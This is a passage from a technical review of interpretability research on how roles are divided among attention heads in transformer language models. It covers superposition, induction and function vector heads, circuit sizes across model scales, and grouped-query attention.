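A model may also spread a role across several heads that each take part in other roles, which is called attention head superposition. This matters for the counting argument because there are far more combinations of heads than heads. If roles can belong to combinations, a model can hold more roles than it has heads, but those roles interfere with each other.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) proposed the idea with a toy model. The training data over-represented certain skip-trigrams, patterns in which token A followed later by token B makes C the likely next token. In the hard cases, several tokens attended back to the same earlier token, and the right output depended on which one was attending. A single head copies the same information whichever token is attending, so it can't handle several of these patterns without errors. When there were more such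 patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern across at least two heads.

Later work weakened this example, which looks like a small case of the counting argument. One head that copies and one that does the opposite can solve the task exactly, so the model didn't need to compress anything. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that the researchers who proposed the example later decided it wasn't quite superposition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* offers another version, in which the output depends on a combination of several earlier tokens.

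Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes training a model with only two attention heads to reproduce the combined output of five. The model arranged the five original heads in a regular geometric pattern across its two, as earlier toy models had done with features and neurons. But this tended to happen only if each original head moved a small amount of specific information. If the heads moved information broadly, there was mostly no superposition. So even a severe shortage of heads may not lead a model to pack roles together in this way.

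The evidence in real language models is mixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The substitute had 100,000 learned features, each of which could mix the original heads' attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

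How common superposition across heads seems depends on the method. About a quarter of the attention units in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention* span several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts and finds that no query or key part belongs exclusively to one head. This finding is only weak evidence of superposition, because a part can have some weight in a head without doing anything important there. Luger and colleagues suspect that superposition occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Heads with multiple roles are well documented, so they give the capacity explanation firmer support.

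### Whether larger models use the extra room

The example with 30 roles assumed that the larger model learns the same roles as the smaller one. If it learns more, the extra heads may not lower the average number of roles per head. With 80 roles of 8 heads each, a 384-head model would have 640 head–role pairs, or an average of 1.67 roles per head, the same as in the smaller model. The average would also rise if each role used more heads.

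Larger models could plausibly learn more roles, because one familiar role can have many variants. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 often match identical tokens, while some in later layers match rhymes, translations, antonyms or family relations. $R$ depends on whether these variants count as one role or several.

A census of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B also suggests that having many heads doesn't guarantee that each is specialised. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts each head's attention by the operation it performs, excluding attention to "sink" tokens, which absorb weight the head isn't using. For the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Mistral-7B has seven times as many heads as GPT-2 small, yet most of them still mix several kinds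 of attention. A head that mixes operations might still have a single role, however, since one role might need several operations.

*Interpreting Transformers* states that larger models pack more functions into each head, but cites no measurement. If this were true, roles would increase faster than heads as models get larger.

Other evidence fits the capacity explanation better but doesn't establish it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares how well two Pythia models track the meanings of ambiguous words. The 410-million-parameter model has 16 times as many heads as the 14-million-parameter model. Removing heads did about 30 times as much damage in the smaller model. Each head there might have had more roles, or the larger model might have had spare heads with the same role.

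Training might not separate a model's roles even if the model has room for it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests this for the residual stream. The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The models represented each process in its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, even when the stream was much wider than necessary. In this setting, at least, training does separate signals when there is room.

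The same separation need not occur in the heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on data of this kind and finds that heads can specialise in one process, work together on one, or contribute to several. The correct prediction depends only on the sum of the heads' contributions, so many divisions of labour produce the same answer. Which one emerges depends on the data and the course of training as well as the number of heads. This is a problem for any version of the capacity explanation in which only the number of heads matters.

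### Counting heads or counting dimensions

Capacity could also mean the total dimensions across a layer's heads. A layer with 16 heads of dimension 128 and a layer with 4 heads of dimension 512 both have 2,048 dimensions in total. The first layer has four times as much room for separate roles if the number of heads is the limit, but the same amount if total dimensions are. We can't distinguish these possibilities by comparing GPT-2 models, because their head dimension is fixed and so both counts rise together.

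Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a reason to count both. He asks how many relations between tokens a single layer can store, where a relation means that one token should attend to another. In his model, the total key dimension needed is roughly

$$D_K \approx \frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $m'$ is the number of relations and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. Total dimension therefore sets the limit. But for a fixed total, many small heads can store more relations than a few large ones, because each head then holds fewer relations that can interfere with one another. A wider residual stream also reduces the dimension needed, so a larger model could gain capacity without any extra heads.

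In other settings, the split into heads hardly matters. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) trained linear transformers, which leave out the step that makes positions compete for attention, with 1 to 8 heads of dimension 8 to 64. The total size of the layer's memory, $H d_{\text{head}}^2$, explained 98% of the variation in log error on a retrieval task, while the number of heads explained about 20%. When total size was equal, more heads helped in only half of the comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Adler, whose argument for several heads depends on positions competing for attention.

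Neither head count nor head width can always replace the other. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) describes a function that a few full-width heads can compute but that would take an enormous number of narrow heads to approximate. Conversely, Hsu and Xu show that finding whether an odd number of $n$ bits are ones takes at least $n$ heads, however wide, if a linear classifier reads their combined output.

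Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, varied the two counts separately in real language models. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how some layers divided a fixed total dimension into heads. Those layers can attend to the whole text, while the rest see only the last 512 tokens. They then counted retrieval heads, which find and copy a planted piece of information from a long text. The results are averages over three training runs:

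| Head dimension | Heads in full-attention layers | Retrieval heads | Share of heads | Heads left for other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 89.0 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 39.7 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 17.7 |

The number of retrieval heads stayed about the same, although the total number of heads fell by three quarters. If other roles also need a fixed number of heads, they must share far fewer heads in the last model, and overlap should rise. If total dimension matters instead, overlap should stay the same. Tokui and colleagues didn't measure whether the retrieval heads had other roles, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. They did find that models with fewer, wider heads were better at retrieval. In a 3-billion-parameter version, dividing the number of these heads by four did not reduce average performance on short tasks, so any additional sharing did little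 harm.

The capacity explanation can fit almost any result if "capacity" can mean heads in one case and dimensions in another, or if the number of roles can grow as needed. It becomes testable if it is narrowed to the claim that head count determines overlap when training is equal. Adding heads should then lower the overlap. Two models with the same number of heads, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, should show the same overlap apart from variation between training runs, even if one has wider heads or more parameters.

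## The specialisation explanation: training narrows what each head does

The best evidence for the specialisation explanation comes from comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Some heads do one job at an early checkpoint and another at a later one. Extra heads can't explain this change, because the model has the same number of heads throughout training.

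Training should also narrow a head's role if interference between two roles in one head makes predictions worse. Such interference raises the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so training favours any change that moves one of the roles to another head. On this account, a shared head is a sign that training is incomplete. But the argument applies only where sharing a head makes predictions worse, so it gives little reason to expect training to separate two roles that rarely come up in the same text.

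### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt studied the heads behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model can answer "slow" without further training. Many researchers had credited this ability to induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed another candidate, heads that produce a compact vector representing the task, which in this example is to give the opposite. When researchers add this function vector to the model's activations, the model performs the task even without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt call the heads that produce it function vector (FV) heads.

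They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The models have 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 48 to 1,200 heads. The induction score measures attention on repeated random text, averaged over 1,000 sequences and scaled to between 0 and 1.

The FV score measures a head's effect on the model's answers. For each task $t$, Yin and Steinhardt averaged the head's output over 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, which gives a vector $\bar{a}^t$. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, the task, and mostly loses their particular words. They then shuffled the answers within each prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, and ran the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with and without $\bar{a}^t$ in place of the head's output $a$:

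$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A head scores high if its average output alone pushes the model back towards the right answer. The final score averages over many tasks, including translation, antonyms and naming a country's capital.

One score measures where a head attends on random text, while the other measures how its output affects real tasks. A head could score high on both, and a low overlap could partly reflect the difference between the tests.

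### Overlap at the top of the two rankings

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score and calculated what share of the induction heads were also FV heads. The overlap was zero in seven models and between 5% and 15% in the other five. The FV heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the two groups are mostly distinct.

However, the FV heads in most models were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. A typical FV head therefore scores higher on induction than nine in ten of the model's heads but misses the top 2%, so the cut-off hides much of the relationship between the two scores. When Yin and Steinhardt used longer lists of heads in a later experiment, the lists overlapped more.

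The specialisation explanation would gain support if the overlap fell from the smaller models to the larger ones. These figures can't show such a fall, because the lists for the smaller models are too short:

| Models | Heads | Heads in top 2% | Overlap if one head is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | 100% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 33% |
| Pythia 160M, GPT-2 small | 144 | 3 | 33% |
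| Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-2 medium | 384 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 14 | 7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 24 | 4% |

An overlap of 5% to 15% is impossible in the four models with the fewest heads, so all four must be among the seven with zero overlap. The five models that show overlap all have at least 384 heads. At face value, overlap is more common in models with more heads, which is the opposite of what the specialisation explanation predicts.

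But in a small model, zero overlap is weak evidence that the roles are separate. If each of three induction heads had a 10% chance of also being an FV head, there would be no overlap 73% of the time. Some of the non-zero values are also weak evidence of sharing. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 5% overlap between two lists of 20 is one shared head, and two random lists of that size would share at least one head about a third of the time. They would share three heads, a 15% overlap, less than 1% of the time.

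### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter for in-context learning by replacing the outputs of between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with their averages. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to compute the FV scores. Removing the top FV heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing the top induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

Some of that damage might come from induction heads that also work as FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion, removing the top induction heads except those in the top 2% for FV score, and the top FV heads except those in the top 2% for induction score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the remaining FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially.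 The gap between the two ablations widened with model size, from almost nothing in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that FV heads are the main source of in-context learning, especially in larger models.

The widening gap is their closest result to a size trend in specialisation. It could mean that larger models separate the two functions more cleanly, but the exclusion rule could also produce it without any head changing its role. Suppose ten heads carry function vectors in every model. In GPT-2 small, sparing the top 2% protects only three of them, and ablating induction heads can remove some of the other seven because the two scores are correlated. In a model with 1,024 heads, the rule spares 20, enough to protect all ten, so the gap would widen simply because the model has more heads.

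Another measure of in-context learning, the token-loss difference, shows the opposite trend. It is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, so it measures how much the model gains from a longer context. In the models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing FV heads did, but the gap between the two effects shrank with model size. If larger models separated the functions more cleanly, the gap should widen on both measures.

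*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division of labour in three newer models of up to 3 billion parameters. Removing FV heads hurt performance on example-based tasks more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger drop in the gain from a longer context. The two groups appear to have different main functions, at least in models of this size.

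### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also computed both scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their average score rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards.

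Many heads that became strong FV heads had started as induction heads. At early checkpoints, their induction scores were as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head, and the heads that finished as induction heads had low FV scores at every checkpoint.

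The capacity explanation doesn't account for this pattern by itself. A model may need more roles as it learns, but since it gains no new heads, the average head should take on more roles rather than lose one it already has.

Yin and Steinhardt give two possible interpretations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and training replaces this simpler mechanism with one that works better. This fits the findings that induction heads appear first, that heads change from induction to FV and not the reverse, and that removing the remaining induction heads has little effect. The main evidence against it is that some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, so induction is not a necessary first stage. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

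Their other interpretation is that a head that seems to switch functions may combine both, and perhaps others, and that its induction score falls because its attention now serves several purposes. This would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated. The ablation with exclusion is evidence against this interpretation, because removing FV heads outside the top 2% for induction still does substantial harm. If FV heads worked by combining induction with something else, those with little induction should matter less.

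That objection is weaker than it looks, because exclusion spares only the top 2% of induction heads. FV heads typically rank just below that cutoff, so many of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed may still have done some induction.

The attention patterns of FV heads also make combination plausible. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* examined GPT-J, an earlier open model, and found that the heads with the largest effects attend most strongly to the answers in the prompt's examples. An induction head would often do the same, because when the current token is a colon, it attends to the tokens that followed earlier colons, which are the answers. Some, but not all, of the GPT-J heads also showed the induction pattern on random repeated text. A head could therefore begin to carry function vectors by changing what it copies, with little change to where it attends.

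A falling score doesn't prove that a head has stopped contributing to its original behaviour, either. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through training in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. The set of induction heads changed considerably, and many early ones lost the attention pattern that defines an induction head. Some became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token, and removing these no longer affected the model's ability to continue a repeated pattern. Others became duplicate-token heads, and removing those still impaired this ability.

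The two interpretations differ in how the number of roles per head changes during training. Under replacement, a head starts with induction, performs both functions for a while and ends with function vectors alone. It has one role at both the start and the end, so training narrows it only relative to the middle stage. Under combination, the head goes from one role to two. The Pythia curves therefore show that training can change a head's role without changing the number of heads, but they don't show that the average head becomes narrower.

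### How heads become different from one another

A head can also specialise without moving from one named role to another. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, looked for such changes without choosing the roles in advance. They studied a two-layer transformer with no MLPs and measured how precisely training had determined each head's weights.

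Their measure starts from a trained model and asks which nearby settings of one head's weights would be almost as good. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings that change the loss by less than $\epsilon$ while all other weights stay fixed. The refined local learning coefficient describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0^+} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

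Suppose a head has only two weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, measured from their trained values, and the loss rises by $v_1^2 + v_2^2$. The acceptable settings form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area and $\lambda = 1$. If $v_2$ has no effect on the loss, the acceptable settings form a strip whose area is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. A higher coefficient means that specifying the head takes more information, so the coefficient measures the head's complexity.

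Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by randomly disturbing the weights and recording the average rise in loss. This method assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

The heads had similar coefficients early in training and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves, the groups matched the types of head: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which memorise common token sequences. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many sequences ended with high ones.

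The same coefficient can reveal finer differences when the loss is measured on one kind of text. The model's two induction heads had nearly identical values on the full training data, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Removing that head most harmed the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Whether the two heads share a role therefore depends on how finely roles are distinguished.

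Several heads in this model also changed roles, from helping to predict simple token sequences at step 8,500 to being previous-token, current-token or induction heads at the end of training. Some first-layer heads lost the simple sequences they had stored and began to supply information to second-layer heads, which began to handle harder patterns such as nested brackets. This supports the Pythia result with a different method. But training didn't narrow every head, since the multigram heads still stored many unrelated sequences at the end.

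Heads in different layers of the same model can also diverge from one another at different speeds. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia 1.4B and found that those in layer 13 diverged fastest. A comparison between models of different depths therefore needs to account for where in the network the heads are.

Small mathematical models help explain why heads diverge. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a single layer that must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. That token carries a mixture of hidden features, and the layer averages the outputs of its heads. At first, all heads move together towards the average signal. They separate later, starting with the strongest feature and then weaker ones.

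With the standard attention rule and two features, each head in this model settles on a combination of both features. One head responds when both are positive, another when the first is positive and the second negative, and so on. Sagitova and colleagues then changed the rule so that a head could contribute almost nothing when it had no good match, and the heads tended towards single features. Longer training would not have had the same effect, so part of what looks like specialisation may depend on the architecture.

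They also found that adding heads moved some heads further from the average. Head count can therefore affect how far heads specialise, so a comparison that varies both head count and training would not separate the two explanations.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, come closer to isolating the effect of training. They trained a small version of BERT from scratch on datasets of different sizes, keeping the architecture unchanged. For each model, they measured how often the best head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This accuracy rose sharply once the dataset reached a certain range of sizes. More data can therefore produce a specialised head even when the number of heads is fixed. However, the measure does not show whether that head has dropped its other roles.

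Catteau and colleagues also found that heads can become different without specialising. In a version of the single-layer model, two heads trained on too little data sometimes developed distinct attention vectors, but the difference only reflected noise in the training examples, and both heads responded to the underlying features in the same way. Evidence of specialisation must therefore show that heads do different useful work, not only that they have diverged.

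### Whether larger models differentiate further

To explain why small and large models differ, the specialisation explanation must assume that heads change during training and also that they differentiate further in larger models. If heads differentiated to the same extent in both, training could reshape every head and overlap would still be equal at the end. Larger models might differentiate further because they learn faster or reach a lower loss.

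Induction heads don't support the claim about speed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters and added existing ones of up to 7 billion. They found that the number of training steps before induction heads emerge depends on the batch size $B$, which is the number of texts per step, and the context size $C$, which is the length of each text in tokens:

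$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the length of the texts cuts the number of steps by about 35%, and doubling the number of texts per step cuts it by about 23%. The predicted and observed emergence points, expressed in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Model size was not a significant predictor. Yin and Steinhardt's curves are consistent with this, since induction heads appeared near step 1,000 and FV heads near step 16,000 across the Pythia family. Larger models might still complete the change from one role to the other more quickly once it begins, but eight checkpoints are too few to tell.

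Catteau and colleagues' single-layer model gives a reason to expect the reverse. Its heads specialise only when the ratio of training sequences to token dimension passes a threshold, so with more dimensions and the same amount of data, they would be less likely to specialise. The comparison with real transformers is loose, because the dimension in this model describes the data as well as the heads.

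The other possibility is that larger models specialise further because they reach a lower loss. They usually reach a lower loss on the same data, but that could come from learning additional roles as well as from separating existing ones. Kapl and colleagues compared two models that both ended with 36 layers. They trained one in the usual way and built the other by starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating layers from the middle. Both saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

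The grown model had a lower average loss than the ordinary model and solved more school mathematics problems from examples. It also relied more heavily on induction heads, both on example-based tasks and for later tokens in a long text. This suggests that better training doesn't always push a model from induction towards function vectors. The result also shows that two models with the same final architecture can rely on their heads differently because of how they were trained. Kapl and colleagues did not count roles per head, so we don't know whether the grown model's heads were broader or narrower.

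Head width also varies with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear relationship between model size and function vector (FV) scores, but the highest scores in Pythia 1B and 1.4B stood out. These models have head dimensions of 256 and 128, compared with 64 to 80 in others of similar size. They also combined the outputs of each model's top FV heads into a function vector and added it to prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, whose head dimension is only 80. They suggest that a large head dimension relative to model size predicts strong function vectors.

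The evidence for this is preliminary. Llama 2 7B has the same head dimension and number of heads as Pythia 6.9B, yet its FV scores are very low, perhaps because of other differences in architecture. Wide heads may also score higher because each one produces more of its layer's output, rather than because they are more specialised. Pythia 1B has eight heads in each layer and Pythia 2.8B has 32, so replacing one head changes a much larger part of a layer's output in Pythia 1B.

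The specialisation explanation therefore has to claim that, at equal head count, more effective training lowers the number of roles per head, not just that heads change during training. Effectiveness needs a measure that doesn't depend on how narrow the heads are, such as the loss on unseen text. Otherwise any model with narrow heads would count as well trained.

The count of roles per head must also exclude idle heads. In OLMo 1B, one of the models Xu studied, the share of heads classed as attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. If many of those heads had stopped doing anything useful, the average number of roles per head would fall even though no working head had become narrower. The prediction is therefore that, of two models with the same number and width of heads, the one trained to a lower loss should have fewer roles per working head.

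## Whether larger models use more heads for the same role

Both explanations assume that roles become more separate in a larger model. The extra heads could instead duplicate roles that the smaller model already has, which is called role replication. If the number of heads per role grew in proportion to the total number of heads, the larger model would have no more room to separate roles than the smaller one.

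Having more heads perform the same role could also lower task overlap without making any head more specialised, because two tasks could rely most on different ones. This may have happened with the mover heads in GPT-2 XL.

The clearest case of replication comes from a model that Kapl and colleagues grew from four layers by copying layers. They traced its twelve strongest induction heads back to just four heads in the original layers. The copies trained independently, so they could have taken on other roles, but these twelve all kept a strong induction pattern. Copies that lost the pattern would not be among the strongest induction heads, so we don't know how many did. Ordinary models have no copied layers to trace, so the evidence for replication in them comes from counting heads.

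### Circuit size in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues measured circuit size in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used IOI, Greater Than and two grammatical tasks. In one, the model completes "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he", and in the other it follows "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". For each task, they counted the components in the smallest circuit they could find that kept 80% of the model's performance, averaged the count over checkpoints and compared it with model size:

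| Task | Correlation between circuit size and model size |
|---|---|
| Greater Than | 0.90 |
| IOI | 0.72 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 |

They concluded that as models grow, more heads take on the same role instead of each head becoming more specialised. All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance on these tasks, so the larger circuits did not produce noticeably better answers.

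The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Pythia has only six models in this size range, and with six points a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, which only the one for Greater Than does. The 70-million-parameter model never learns IOI, so its small IOI "circuit" isn't a mechanism for the task, but it still contributes to the upward trend. The averages also include early checkpoints, where performance is poor and the circuits mean little.

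The counts also include MLPs, and both grammatical tasks depend mostly on them. Each layer has one MLP, and Pythia 160M has 12 layers while Pythia 1.4B has 24. A circuit that used every MLP would therefore have 12 more components in the larger model, even if the number of heads stayed the same.

Even if larger models' circuits contain more heads, the extra heads may have new roles. Tigges and colleagues found no duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit of Pythia 160M, but they did find them in the larger models' circuits. Showing that larger models use more heads for the same role would require counting the heads in each role separately.

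### Heads that swap roles during training

Tigges and colleagues also found that the heads filling a role can change while the method stays the same. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 began acting as a mover head after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and contribute to the Greater Than task. As the model's main successor head lost this function near the end of training, a head in layer 11 took it over.

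Tigges and colleagues used path patching at each of the three steps of the IOI method to check whether the method had changed as well. For each step, they divided the effect of the heads with known roles by the effect of all heads that could act at that step. At the last step, movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect. Copy suppression heads appeared as negative movers in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help with IOI by making the wrong name less likely. The three ratios stayed fairly stable across checkpoints, even when individual heads changed roles, and were also high in larger models.

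A role can therefore keep the same number of heads while the heads that perform it change. This complicates comparisons between single checkpoints, because two tasks may share a head at one point in training and not at another.

Circuits in the larger models kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next. This is consistent with larger models using more heads for the same role, since losing one head should then change the circuit less. But MLPs that stay in the circuit throughout would also raise the similarity between checkpoints, and larger models have more of them.

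### Rising counts and falling shares

Another way to measure a circuit is to remove heads until the model fails. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated the most important heads one after another until performance had dropped by 80%. The tests were IOI, induction on random sequences, and simple facts such as the capital of France. For the facts, Venkatesh used both the set that each model knew and the 84 that all three Pythia models knew. The percentages below give each count as a share of the model's heads:

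| Test | Pythia 160M (144 heads) | Pythia 1.4B (384 heads) | Pythia 6.9B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 (3.5%) | 2 (0.5%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Induction | Fails the test | 22 (5.7%) | 28 (2.7%) |
| Facts each model knows | 135 (94%) | 36 (9.4%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Facts all three know | 135 (94%) | 50 (13.0%) | 93 (9.1%) |

The induction circuit grows from 22 heads in the smaller model to 28 in the larger one, where Venkatesh describes it as more distributed. But the total number of heads rises from 384 to 1,024, so the circuit's share of the model falls by about half. Some replication may have occurred, but the circuit grew by only 6 heads while the model gained 640.

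Pythia 160M fails the induction test because it predicts the repeated tokens worse than chance. But it has a head in layer 8 with a strong induction pattern, so its missing head count doesn't mean that the role is absent.

The results for facts are hard to interpret as a count of heads per role, because 135 of 144 heads are unlikely to share one role. More probably, attention heads contribute little to recalling those facts, and the model fails only once the ablations have damaged almost everything.

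In Pythia 6.9B, the number of ablations ranges from 4 to 93 depending on the set of facts. The model's average margin, in logits, is 0.65 on all the facts it knows and 1.10 on the easier shared ones. When the margin is small, a slight reduction can change the answer, so the number of ablations depends on the margin as well as on how many heads contribute to the answer.

Other research finds much smaller induction circuits. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports these:

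| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | Total heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3–6 | 144 | 2–4% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

It concludes that the circuit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of heads. However, the models cover only a threefold range of head counts, and the two Pythia models suggest that replication may depend on the number of heads rather than the number of parameters. Pythia 1B has more parameters than Pythia 410M but a third as many heads, and its induction circuit has 3 heads instead of 11. But this is only one pair of models, and the figure for Pythia 410M comes from a broader search over all heads.

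The spread across heads is easier to see in much larger models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's own yes-or-no answer influences its next answer. It copies the outputs of ten heads from a conversation in which the model said yes into one in which it said no, then measures how much of the influence this transfers. Copying the ten most important heads transfers the whole effect in the smallest models, 41–79% of it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28–40% in models with 70 to 72 billion. Copying ten random heads never transfers more than 10%.

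More heads evidently contribute to this effect in the larger models, but the effect is still highly concentrated if ten heads account for a third of it. Ten heads are only about 0.2% of the 5,120 in a model like Llama 3.1 70B.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a reason why a larger model might need more heads for one role. It examines how four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learn from labelled examples in a prompt, including examples whose labels are flipped. The combined effect of one group of heads, called readers, grew from 2.1 nats in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest (a nat is a unit of log probability). A single head can produce only a limited effect. If that limit is $g$ and the model needs a total effect of $m$, the number of heads $k$ must satisfy

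$$k \geq \frac{m}{g}$$

If $g$ stayed the same, an increase from 2.1 to 5.9 would require at least 2.8 times as many heads working at their limit. In this form of replication, each extra head supplies part of the output rather than serving as a spare.

The same models also have a second group of heads, called brakes, that push in the opposite direction. The number of brakes fell from 56 in the 4-billion-parameter model to 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model, while their combined effect fell only from 3.8 to 3.3 nats. Both models have 1,152 heads, so the total number of heads can't explain the drop. Within one model family, the number of heads can apparently rise for one role and fall for another.

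### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh argues that the type of attention matters more than model size. In standard attention, which the Pythia models use, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves

$$r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

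query heads. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so each key-value head serves seven query heads.

Venkatesh repeated the removal test on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Breaking IOI took one ablation in all three, and breaking induction took two to six. The results table also lists one ablation for facts, although the figure in the text is eight for the smallest model. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a circuit into a few heads, because all the query heads in a group depend on one key-value head.

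But each ablation in Qwen2.5 can disable several heads at once. The top five IOI heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer. Heads 6 to 11 share one key-value head, so the five entries probably come from one ablation. In each of the other two Qwen2.5 models, the top five heads also belong to a single group of seven. One "head" in the Qwen2.5 results may therefore be six or seven query heads, compared with the two to five separate heads that break IOI in Pythia. The experiment can't show whether IOI depends on one query head in the group or on all of them.

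Another problem is that, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the bottleneck for both IOI and facts is the same group of heads in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing this group may damage the model's processing in general. Venkatesh's control for IOI, removing a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

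Evidence from other model families suggests that grouped-query attention is not enough to concentrate a circuit in a few heads. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested how six models, all with grouped-query attention, answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They concluded that the Qwen models rely on one or two heads, while Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B spread the computation over many components.

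Bhardia and colleagues patched the output of one query head at a time, so their method avoids the problem of disabling a whole group. They list the ten largest effects for each model, and the share that comes from the top two heads is a rough measure of concentration:

| Model | Query heads | Top two heads' share of the ten largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 33% |
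| Qwen3 1.7B | 448 | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 48% |
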